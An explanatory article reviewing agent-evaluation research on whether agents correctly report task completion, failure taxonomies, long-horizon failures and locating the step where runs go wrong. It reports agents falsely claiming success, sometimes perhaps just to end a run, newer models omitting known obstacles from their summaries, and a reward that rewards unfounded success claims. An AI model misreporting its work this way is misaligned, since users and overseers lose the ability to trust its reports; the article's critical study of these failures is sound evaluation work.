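A benchmark can test whether an agent knows that it has finished by requiring it to say so and then checking the answer. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this with VIGIL, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, and tested 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these models now have more capable successors.

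At each step, the agent sees one image from its own point of view and can move, look up or down, or act on an object by selecting a point in the image. There are eight kinds of task, with 125 examples of each. In the simplest, the agent has to identify an object or walk up to it, and in the hardest it has to move an obstacle first. The step limits range from 5 to 40, so the tasks are short compared with those in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.

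The agent can end a run only by submitting a report with a status, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed". The software never confirms that an action worked or that the task is complete. Chen and colleagues left out this confirmation because an agent that received it could repeat it in the report.

VIGIL gives each run two scores:

- W (world-state completion) is 1 if the hidden state of the house meets the goal when the run ends, and 0 otherwise.
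- B (benchmark success) is 1 if W is 1, the agent's last action is a report, and the report matches the state of the house. Otherwise, it is 0.

Averaged over all the tasks, W and B become percentages, and B can never exceed W. W minus B is the share of runs in which the agent met the goal but did not correctly report it.

The headphones order shows the two ways a report can go wrong. The agent that never pressed the confirmation button but announced that the headphones were on their way would have W = 0 and a false report. Suppose another agent placed the order correctly but didn't notice the confirmation page and kept shopping until it ran out of steps, possibly ordering a second pair. It would have W = 1 but no report.

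In one of the eight kinds of task, the agent has to report the state of an object, such as whether a microwave is open, without changing anything. In one example, the microwave is closed and visible from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reported this correctly, while Doubao-Seed-1.8 reported that it was open. W is 1 on these tasks as long as the object is observable at the end, so most models score above 80% on them. A score of 95% adds about 12 percentage points to a model's overall W without the model changing anything in the house.

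These tasks also require the agent to use specific words. RoboBrain2.5-4B had a W of 94.4% on them but a B of zero, because it always reported "success" or "fail" instead of naming the object's state. The zero reflects a failure to follow the reporting format and is little evidence of whether the model could see that a door was open.

### Two agents that reach the goal equally often

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B met the goal almost equally often, but Doubao's B was 19.7 points higher, a difference that a single success rate would leave out.

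| | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
| W | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| B | 37.1% | 17.4% |
| Gap, W minus B | 3.3 points | 22.5 points |
| Runs that met the goal but had no report | 17 | 201 |
| Runs that met the goal but had a wrong report | 16 | 24 |
| Runs with a false report of success | 353 | 49 |

InternVL's main problem was that it never submitted a report in about half of the runs in which it met the goal. After meeting the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house. The step limit doesn't seem to explain the missing reports, because each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail took two steps or fewer, on average, to report correctly after meeting the goal.

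This pattern is also fairly stable. Chen and colleagues ran InternVL a second time and got almost the same results. They also removed two instructions against claiming success too readily, in case these had discouraged InternVL from reporting. Its B rose only to 18.9%, and the share of runs without a report rose from 66.1% to 68.2%. They did not repeat the runs of Doubao and the other models available only through a company's service, but a difference of almost 20 points over 1,000 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

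Doubao's B is more than twice InternVL's, but a smaller share of its success reports were true, as the last row of the table shows. Excluding tasks that ask for an object's state, Doubao reported success correctly 271 times and falsely 353 times, so about 43% of its success reports were true. InternVL's counts were 105 and 49, so about 68% were true. A user who wants as many tasks as possible finished and confirmed would choose Doubao, but one who plans to act on the reports without checking them would have more reason to trust InternVL.

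Neither rate would be good enough for unsupervised work. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning that it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant to the task. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge what it sees, or may report success simply to end the run. The agent's behaviour alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

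### Why a small gap can mislead

An agent can have a small gap between W and B and still report falsely in most of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was 4.1 points, close to Doubao's 3.3 and not far from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.3. But 69.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs ended in a false report, compared with 24.6% of Gemini's.

The gap only covers runs in which the agent met the goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 25.2% of its runs, which limited how large its gap could be, and its many false reports in the other runs did not affect the gap. An agent that immediately reported success on every task that required some action would have a gap of zero on those tasks, because it would never meet a goal without reporting it.

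For the same reason, the gap tends to shrink as tasks become harder. On tasks that require the agent to clear an obstacle first, InternVL had a W of 1.6% and a B of 0.8%. The gap was only 0.8 points because the agent almost never had a success to report. A benchmark of very long tasks, where few runs reach the goal, would have the same problem.

Dividing B by W shows that Gemini correctly reported about 98% of the goals it met, Claude Sonnet 4 about 84%, and InternVL about 44%. But this ratio also leaves out false reports in failed runs, so an evaluator needs to count those separately.

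B has a further weakness if developers use it as a training reward. On tasks that require the agent to achieve something, a true report of success scores 1, while a truthful report of failure and a false report of success both score 0. An agent that is unsure whether it has succeeded therefore can't lower its score by claiming that it has. Chen and colleagues calculated that if every run had ended with a report of "success" and nothing else had changed, InternVL's B would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, even though that report is wrong on every task that asks for an object's state. Giving some credit for admitting failure would weaken this incentive, although too much credit could teach an agent to give up early.

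### Does better feedback lead to better reports?

Agents might report badly because they waste steps on practical difficulties, such as repeatedly walking into furniture, and have fewer left to finish the task and report it. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling the agent after each action whether it was too far away to reach an object and whether something had blocked its path. Neither signal indicated whether the task was complete.

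The table gives the changes in percentage points for four of the ten models in this experiment.

| Model | W | B | False reports | Missing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Gemini and Doubao met the goal more often and correctly reported almost all the additional successes. InternVL's results barely changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that solving the problem of completing a task does not automatically solve the separate problem of reporting it.

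InternVL is a weak test of that conclusion because it still ran into many obstacles with the signals. It averaged 7.4 per run, down from 11.9 without them, but each of the other nine models averaged fewer than 7.4 even without the signals. The 201 runs in which InternVL met the goal but never reported it are better evidence, because in those runs it had already overcome any obstacles to the goal.

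Claude Sonnet 4's result shows again that B can hide an improvement. Its false reports fell by 23 points, which would matter a great deal to anyone relying on its reports, but B rose by less than one point. The signals lengthened its average run from 6.8 steps to 10.8. Some runs that would have ended in a false report must instead have ended in another way, such as a truthful report of failure or too many invalid actions. B scores all of these outcomes as zero.

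### Leaving out what went wrong

VIGIL reduces the agent's account of its work to a single word, which makes it easy to check. Agents that do office work or programming usually write a longer summary, which can leave out the most important fact even if every sentence is true. Suppose a user asks for a report on a year's sales, and the file for the third quarter doesn't exist. The agent could total the other three files and not mention the gap. The totals would be correct for the data it had, but the user would think they covered the whole year.

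OpenAI reported that its two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The difference appeared in two tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026. On most of the company's other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

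A newer and more capable model can be worse at reporting problems, and a benchmark that grades only the finished work might not detect this. An evaluator can look for unreported problems by comparing the agent's summary with the trajectory. The summary should mention any error in the trajectory that affected the result. The evaluator needs some judgement, because agents fix many small errors that no user would want to read about.

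OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Leaving an error out of a summary does not by itself show that a model was trying to mislead anyone. The model may have lost track of the error over a long run, or treated a workaround as good enough. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, but the user gets the same incomplete summary in each case.

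The harness can also affect how often this happens. OpenAI added instructions to its Codex harness that substantially reduced the omissions.

The day after the system card came out, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early users of the new models had also complained about unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Evaluators can use such complaints to identify problems, but they can't tell how common those problems are without knowing how many tasks the users tried in total.

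## What kinds of failure are there, and does the mix change as tasks get longer?

False finishes are one of many failure modes. To measure how common each is, evaluators sort failed runs into a failure taxonomy, a set of categories with written definitions. The choice of taxonomy affects the counts, because the same run can be classified as a checking failure under one taxonomy and a memory failure under another. A developer would respond differently to each kind of failure.

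### How evaluators build a taxonomy

People usually start building a taxonomy of failures by reading trajectories. They write a short note, called a code, for each problem they notice, such as "searched for the same product three times". They merge codes that describe the same problem, group the rest into broader categories and write definitions that settle borderline cases. Two or more people then label the same runs independently. If they often disagree, they revise the definitions and try again. Finally, they label hundreds or thousands of runs, usually with an LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels another model's run.

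Researchers at UC Berkeley developed MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy) to classify failures in systems where several agents work together. In an early version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, four experts studied trajectories from five such systems and identified 18 failure modes in four categories. The final version has 14 modes in three categories.

Evaluators often measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa:

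κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one category dominates. Suppose two people each label three quarters of failures as planning errors. Even if they assigned their labels at random, they would both pick that label for about 56% of runs. Agreeing on 80% of runs would then give a kappa of at most 0.54.

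For MAST, three people independently labelled 15 trajectories and reached a kappa of 0.88. That is high, but the rarer of MAST's 14 failure modes can hardly have come up in so few trajectories. MAST's LLM judge matched expert labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026).

Other evaluators start from a codebook fixed in advance, which saves most of the reading and makes studies easier to compare. But a codebook made for one kind of system may not suit another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent keeps its own private context. Three of MAST's failure modes do not occur in these teams, which also fail in several ways that MAST does not cover.

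A fixed list of labels can also influence the labeller. In *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), eight models diagnosed the same short examples with and without a list. Without it, they wrote free text, which software then matched to the labels. Agreement with the intended answers could change substantially when the list was removed. This is only a demonstration, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the examples and the intended answers, and no human checked a sample. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also did not measure how accurately the software matched the text to the labels, so matching errors may explain part of the change.

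Evaluators must also decide how many failure labels a run can have. With one label per run, the shares of the failure types add up to 100%, but the labeller has to choose between problems that may all have mattered. Allowing several labels keeps more information but doesn't show which problem made the run fail.

### What MAST found in IT operations

MAST allows several labels per run. According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), it also links each failure mode to the stage where it typically appears (before, during or after execution).

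| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Instructions, roles, memory and stopping rules | Disobeying the task specification; repeating steps; not recognising when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Communication and coordination | Not asking for clarification; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | Checking the work | Stopping too early; verifying incorrectly |

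In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of IT-Bench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems. They measured success by recall, the share of correct answers that an agent included in its short list. The last two columns come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to the same three models.

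| Model | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run | Incorrect verification, failed runs | Incorrect verification, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models' mistakes cascade, with one early mistake leading to others. The number of failure modes per run is weak evidence for this, because it doesn't show the order of the mistakes or whether one caused another. A longer run also gives an agent more chances to make unrelated mistakes.

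Comparing failed runs with successful ones is more informative than counting failures alone. For example, Kimi K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. Repetition is often harmless in this job, since an engineer may also check the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has worked. A taxonomy applied only to failed runs could have made repetition look like a leading cause of failure.

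Incorrect verification is much more common in failed runs than in successful ones, and Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure. Some of that association probably comes from how incorrect verification is defined. If an agent checks a wrong answer and accepts it, the check was incorrect by definition, whereas a careless check of a right answer may go unnoticed. Sebin and colleagues also call incorrect verification "fatal" in one place and recoverable in another. They base the recoverable label on how often it appears in successful runs, including half of GPT-OSS-120B's, although that model can't have had many successes.

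MAST was developed for teams of agents, so some of its category names are misleading here. Sebin and colleagues extend "inter-agent misalignment" to cover communication between an agent and its environment. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, this category has a prevalence of 32.3%, but withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input account for only 2.7 percentage points of that. A reader who saw only the category total might try to fix communication between agents, even though most of the problems lay elsewhere.

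### One run with two diagnoses

*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) labels the earliest error that contributed to each failed run by the stage at which it arose and by its mechanism, or how it arose. The six stages are observation, representation, internal state, reasoning, action and verification. The nine mechanisms include misinterpreting a fact, attaching it to the wrong object and relying on outdated information.

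In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent processes an expenses claim. A worksheet shows grade B, but the agent records it as grade A and later pays the full allowance instead of 80%. The stage is representation, because the error first appears in the agent's description of the worksheet, and the mechanism is misinterpretation. If the agent had read the B correctly but assigned it to another part of the claim, the mechanism would be wrong association. Zhao and colleagues wrote questions to distinguish such cases, for example whether an agent chose the wrong target or chose the right one and clicked on something else.

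The scheme can matter a lot, as a hypothetical run shows. A user asks an agent to archive all files more than a year old, except contracts.

1. The agent lists the old files and notes that three are contracts.
2. It moves some of the files until the archive runs out of space, then spends several steps fixing that.
3. It moves all the remaining old files, including the three contracts.
4. It checks that no old files remain in the original folder, finds none and reports success.

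Under MAST, the run could receive at least two labels: disobeying the task specification at step 3 and incorrect verification at step 4. The empty list at step 4 was evidence that the agent had moved the contracts, so the check was not just too weak.

Fine-MFA would label only the error at step 3. A labeller would probably choose "internal state" as the stage, because the agent failed to retrieve something it had noted earlier, and "information omission" as the mechanism. The faulty check would appear in a separate record of how the error spread. Either of two changes could have prevented the failure. A developer who read the MAST labels might improve the final check, while one who read the Fine-MFA labels might have the harness repeat the exception before each batch.

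The two-label scheme is also hard for models to apply. Zhao and colleagues tested five models, alone and in two harnesses, on 270 failed runs from computer-use and simulated household tasks. They awarded 100 points for getting both labels right, 50 for the mechanism alone and 25 for the stage alone. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, averaged 35.6, so it got both labels right in at most 36% of runs. It scored 75.7 for supporting its diagnoses with evidence from the trajectory, which suggests that a failure can be labeled wrongly even when the diagnosis is well supported.

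AgentAtlas uses a different pair of axes. One records whether the agent made the right control decision: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover. The other describes what went wrong in the trajectory, using nine categories adapted from the earlier AgentRx dataset, with separate labels for the kind of mistake and its impact. The control axis can capture stopping too early, which none of the nine categories covers. In the headphones run described earlier, the agent stopped when it should have either acted or asked the user to confirm the purchase.

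The impact label helps a developer decide what to fix first. An agent that enters the wrong file name may waste a step or delete something important, and most taxonomies would put both mistakes in the same category.

### Which categories recur?

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, combined the failure categories of 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks. They listed more than sixty categories and merged them into six clusters:

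- errors in calling tools, such as inventing a tool's name or giving it the wrong input
- failures to plan or to satisfy several constraints at once
- deterioration over long runs
- poor coordination between agents
- unsafe actions, including obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page
- benchmark scores that do not measure what they claim to measure

The first five describe agents, while the last describes benchmarks. Tool errors are among the most clearly supported, because two separate projects produced overlapping lists of them, one with seven types and the other with four. Another recurring pattern is that agents invent missing information instead of asking for it.

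Albayaydh and colleagues take the agreement between independent papers as evidence that their clusters are sound. But they searched for papers on tool use, web navigation, planning, multi-agent and long tasks, and safety, so clusters resembling those topics were likely to emerge. Some of their groupings are also debatable. They group inventing tool names with making the wrong number of calls, although an agent can call the right tool too many times. They map MAST's categories onto the coordination and benchmark-validity clusters, but MAST's verification category concerns agents checking their own work, not whether a benchmark is valid. They acknowledge that other researchers might draw the boundaries differently.

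### Making the same tasks longer

None of these taxonomies shows whether the mix of failures changes with task length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* studies this with a benchmark called HORIZON. It measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, the fewest actions an optimal agent would need.

HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent cannot skip, such as making a log file read-only and checking that this worked before making it writable. Breadth extension joins separate subtasks, such as finding out what customers think of a brush and then looking up the cost of two orders. The tasks cover websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot with two arms.

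The seven failure categories draw on earlier papers and on failure mode and effects analysis, a method that engineers use to anticipate how a product or process could fail. Four are process-level risks, which arise as the agent works:

- **Environment:** something changes outside the agent's control, or the agent fails to notice a change.
- **Instruction:** the request is unclear, or the agent understands only part of it.
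- **Planning:** the agent chooses the wrong subtasks, order or action.
- **History error accumulation:** later steps build on an earlier mistake.

The other three are design-level risks, which reflect limits of the agent:

- **Memory limitation:** the agent needs information that no longer fits in the text the model can read.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the information is still there, but the agent stops using it. (In machine learning, this term usually means losing an old skill while training on a new one.)
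- **False assumption:** the agent treats something it has not checked as a fact.

The study analysed 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both of which now have much stronger successors. An LLM judge assigned one primary failure category to each of the 1,995 runs that failed.

| Domain | Runs | Success rate | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 24.1% | Planning 74.9%, environment 11.3% |
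| Operating systems | 2,146 | 40.3% | Planning 36.7%, instruction 25.9% |
| Databases | 84 | 36.9% | Planning 79.3%, false assumption 7.5% |
| Robot | 135 | 42.2% | Planning 94.9% |

Success fell as tasks grew longer in all four domains, usually suddenly rather than steadily. It fell at the shortest lengths on website tasks, and at longer lengths on operating-system and database tasks. The robot results include exact figures for four task lengths.

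| Model | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

These percentages are consistent with only 27 runs per length, but the decline is too large to be chance. The website and operating-system results probably exaggerate the first drop, because their starting tasks were ones GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, and some of those successes may have been lucky. The differences between domains are also hard to interpret, because the website tasks grew by breadth and the operating-system tasks by depth.

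### Did the mix of failures shift?

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* concludes that the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer, and that planning and memory failures become more important. This is plausible because a longer task offers more ways to plan badly, and a longer trajectory is more likely to exceed the amount of text a model can read.

The published breakdowns do not test this, however, because they show each category's share by domain and by model but not by task length. The totals would be the same even if planning accounted for 75% of website failures at every length.

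The setup also explains some of the planning failures. In the robot tasks, the agent wrote a complete list of movements before the simulator carried them out. The agent had no later steps at which to forget an instruction or overlook a change, so almost any failure would count as a planning error.

The shares also don't support the paper's claim that catastrophic forgetting is a dominant problem. For GPT-5-mini, the three design-level categories make up 20.8% of failures and memory limitation accounts for 18.3%, which leaves at most 2.5% for forgetting. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4 leaves at most 4.4%. Elsewhere the paper puts the design-level share for all runs at 27.5%, which cannot be right if the two models' shares are 20.8% and 6.6%.

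The mix of failures differed considerably between models, so changing the model could change the mix a great deal even if the tasks stayed the same. Environment failures made up 32.5% of Claude's failures, while memory limitation made up only 2.2%. It is not entirely clear which models were tested, because one chart's caption attributes the same results to the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

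The labels are uncertain. Two experts labelled 40 failed runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.61. The judge and a human annotator agreed more closely on 40 runs, with a kappa of 0.84. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than the experts, because it may interpret the categories as that one annotator did, and another expert might have disagreed with both. Either kappa could also change noticeably with more runs.

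Some categories overlap, which helps explain the disagreement. The definitions of instruction failures, false assumptions and planning errors all include premature stopping. In two of the paper's examples, a web agent reads the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, and then leaves the page without reporting it. The paper classes one as history error accumulation and attributes the other to the agent's working memory.

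In the invented archive run, the agent broke an instruction because it forgot an exception, which fits HORIZON's definition of catastrophic forgetting well. But a decision rule in the paper for labelling its short examples checks for broken instructions before forgetting, so the run would count as an instruction failure. If the judge checks in a similar order, the published shares understate forgetting.

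### Tasks that are long for people

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured task length by how long a person would need. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times in each of two harnesses, which gave 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

The decline depended on the kind of work. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person just as long. An agent can process a whole file with one command, while a person has to read every page.

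The same four models led on both short and very long tasks, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.80, although Khanal and colleagues report that the rankings changed substantially. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place to fourth, and its success rate dropped from 94.9% to 66.7%. Llama 3.3 70B rose from seventh place to sixth in their results, but they describe it as rising to third or fourth on the longest tasks. Choosing a model by its short-task results would have been a reasonable first step here, but those results would not have shown GLM's decline.

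They also found that two of the best models had more "meltdowns", where an agent stops working coherently and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent results. On the longest tasks, their detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. Of the other eight models, only Kimi K2.5 had any flagged runs (4%). They suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in meltdowns.

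The detector measures something else. It calculates the entropy, or variety, of the tools used in the last five calls:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of the calls that used a particular tool. The detector reports a meltdown when H exceeds 1.711 and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

| Last five calls | Entropy in bits | High enough to count? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 | No |
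| Two tools twice each, a third once | 1.52 | No |
| One tool twice, three others once each | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

The agent therefore has to use at least four different tools in five calls. An agent stuck in a loop with one tool has an entropy of zero, so the detector would miss it. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs a test could trigger the detector while working normally. Khanal and colleagues originally required a sudden rise in entropy to exclude normal exploration, but set the minimum rise to zero, so any increase is enough. The results show that DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 used a wider variety of tools in quick succession, but not that they lost coherence more often.

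The study's second harness is a better test of whether forgetting causes failures on long tasks. It gave agents a notebook whose contents the model saw at every step. If forgetting were a common cause, the notebook should have helped, but none of the ten models improved on the two longest groups of tasks. Six did worse, including Kimi K2.5, whose partial-credit score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Forgetting may still have caused some failures, since the notebook used up steps and context space, but these results give little support to the idea that it was the main problem.

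### Are longer tasks also harder?

A longer task may be harder for reasons other than its length. In Khanal and colleagues' study, the short tasks, such as correcting one function, were different in kind from the long ones, such as converting a whole program to a newer version of its language. HORIZON comes closer to isolating length because it extends existing tasks, but joining two easy subtasks can create a problem that neither had alone. In one robot run, the agent picked up a cube and then reached for a second one with the same gripper without putting the first one down.

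The robot results suggest that such problems were common. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92.6% of the shortest tasks. If a longer task were just five such tasks in a row, and success in each were independent, GPT-5-mini would complete about 68% of the longer tasks. But its success rate was only 40.7% at the second-shortest length.

The point at which agents failed also suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start. Khanal and colleagues counted runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask, which was usually the easiest. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended this early rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. About a third of its runs on the longest tasks failed, so roughly three quarters of those failures came before the end of the first subtask. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%, which was about half of its failures on the longest tasks.

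Khanal and colleagues interpret these early failures as a sign that agents persist in their mistakes. That may be true, but an agent that fails on its first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors or forget instructions. The longer instructions may have confused the agent, or the first subtask may have been harder than its equivalent in a short task. Trouble with live web searches could also explain some of GLM's early failures, because it succeeded in only half of the longer web research tasks, compared with at least 77% of the longer tasks in the other two domains.

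An evaluator could separate length from difficulty by testing the same subtask alone, at the start of a long task, and at the end of one. If an agent completes it 95% of the time alone but only 60% when it comes at the start of a long task, being part of the longer task has made it harder. If success stays at 95% at the start and falls to 60% at the end, the cause is more likely something that happened during the run. Labelling the failures in each position would show whether forgetting, poor planning or an earlier mistake became more common.

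## At which step did the run go wrong, and who can find it?

Knowing that an agent planned badly doesn't tell a developer which of its 200 steps to examine. Evaluators who look for that step use at least three definitions:

- The first mistake is the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* uses this definition. It counts only decisions that the agent commits to, so reading an irrelevant file is not a mistake.
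- The critical failure step is the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. This definition comes from Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*.
- The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. It comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*

Suppose a user asks an agent to invite this year's committee to a meeting at 3 p.m. and to attach the approved budget.

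| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Adds last year's members, although the folder also contains this year's list |
| 2 | Notices the newer list and corrects the recipients |
| 3 | Sets the time to 2 p.m. |
| 4 | Attaches the draft budget instead of the approved one |
| 5 | Reviews the invitation, but checks only the recipients |
| 6 | Sends the invitation |

The first mistake is at step 1, but the agent repaired it and it did not affect the result. The critical failure step is step 3, because the agent never corrects the time. Correcting step 3 alone would not have saved the run, because the agent would still have sent the wrong budget, and correcting step 4 alone would have left the wrong time. A full review at step 5 would have exposed both errors while the agent could still fix them. Step 5 is therefore the decisive error, assuming the agent would have fixed what it found.

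The answers also depend on how literally one reads the definitions. Zhang and colleagues assume in their formal definition that every action after the corrected step becomes correct too. Correcting step 1 would then save the run, and the decisive error would always be the first mistake. Barke and colleagues also describe the critical failure as the first "unrecoverable" one. That would be step 6, when the agent sent the invitation, because it could still change the invitation before then.

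The difference also matters in real runs. In one run that both groups labelled, Zhang and colleagues had marked a failure that the system got around by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. Barke and colleagues marked a later step, where the system invented a file path.

Zhang and colleagues labelled 184 failed runs from 127 systems, most of which were built for a single task. Three experts spent 84 hours on the work and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They used the logs to judge what a correction would have achieved, but did not run the corrected version. In 2025, the best automated method correctly identified the step where the run went wrong in only 14.2% of runs.

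### What happens after the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, published in September 2026, follows runs beyond their first mistake. It covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 of computer use in a terminal, 565 of software engineering and 102 of biological data analysis. The agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, most of which now have much stronger successors.

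Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it occurred at. For the science runs, the annotation tool showed suggestions from language models, which may have drawn both annotators towards the same step. The software and computer-use runs have a label for every step, based partly on existing datasets.

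An LLM judge then sorted the 6,967 mistakes in the software and computer-use runs, using a codebook of 88 categories in ten families. Ten of the categories never occurred. The judge also labeled each mistake as either a root fault (a new error) or a consequence of an earlier one. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family | Approximate number of root faults |
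|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as invalid or repeated commands | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning, such as false assumptions | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment, such as missing setup | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
| The other six families | 13.2% | 45% | 410 |

The study concludes that reasoning and planning errors start failures, while faulty actions are mostly symptoms. This is true of the share of each error family that are root faults, but faulty actions are so common that they still include more root faults than any other family. First mistakes are stronger evidence for the study's conclusion, since 46% were reasoning or planning errors and 24% were faulty actions.

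A second judge sorted the same mistakes to test the labels. The judges' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 on the family of mistake and 0.64 on whether it was a root fault, but only 0.30 on the exact category. Both judges were Gemini models, so shared biases may have raised their agreement. A developer could use these results to decide whether to work on planning or tool use, but not to choose between two kinds of planning error.

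### Does one error cause the next?

In these runs, an error was more than 10 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. The earlier calculation, in which an agent with 99% accuracy per step completed only 37% of 100-step tasks, assumed instead that errors are independent.

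*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* treats this as evidence that errors spread, which is plausible, but differences between runs could produce the same pattern. If every computer-use run had a 5.3% chance of a new error after each correct step, about one in five would get through 30 steps without an error (0.947³⁰ is about 0.20). Annotators found no wrong step in 55% of the computer-use runs. Variation in run length would raise the expected share, though probably not to 55%. Errors therefore seem to be concentrated in certain runs, perhaps those with harder tasks or weaker models, where a second mistake would be likely even if the first didn't cause it.

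After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs failed. In 38.5%, the agent never noticed the mistake, and in 72.6% it carried on without correcting it. The study calls the combination of all three a "failure signature", but they occurred together in only 13.7% of runs, compared with about 19% expected if they were unrelated.

Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. The study attributes the difference to feedback, because a software agent can learn what is wrong from a failing test even if it hasn't worked that out itself. Within each of these two main domains, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. Prompting an agent to look for its own mistakes may therefore achieve little unless the agent can also test its repairs.

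### Failed runs that look correct at the end

Annotators labelled the last step correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs (a figure caption gives 83.5%). The study calls these failures silent and describes the runs as ending as if they had succeeded.

It also reports that about 43% of failed runs have no single turning point and that failure builds up gradually in them, but the labels do not show this. The study's counts imply that annotators found nothing wrong with any step of these runs. The annotators may have missed a mistake, the agent may have worked sensibly until its budget ran out, or a hidden test may have required something the task description left out.

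These runs automatically end on a correct step, so they supply about half of the silent failures. Without them, the share falls to roughly 41% in software engineering and 78% in computer use. Even then, an agent whose last step is correct may not be claiming success. It could be reading a file when its time runs out, or reporting that it has failed. The 84.1% therefore does not measure how often agents falsely claim to have finished the task.

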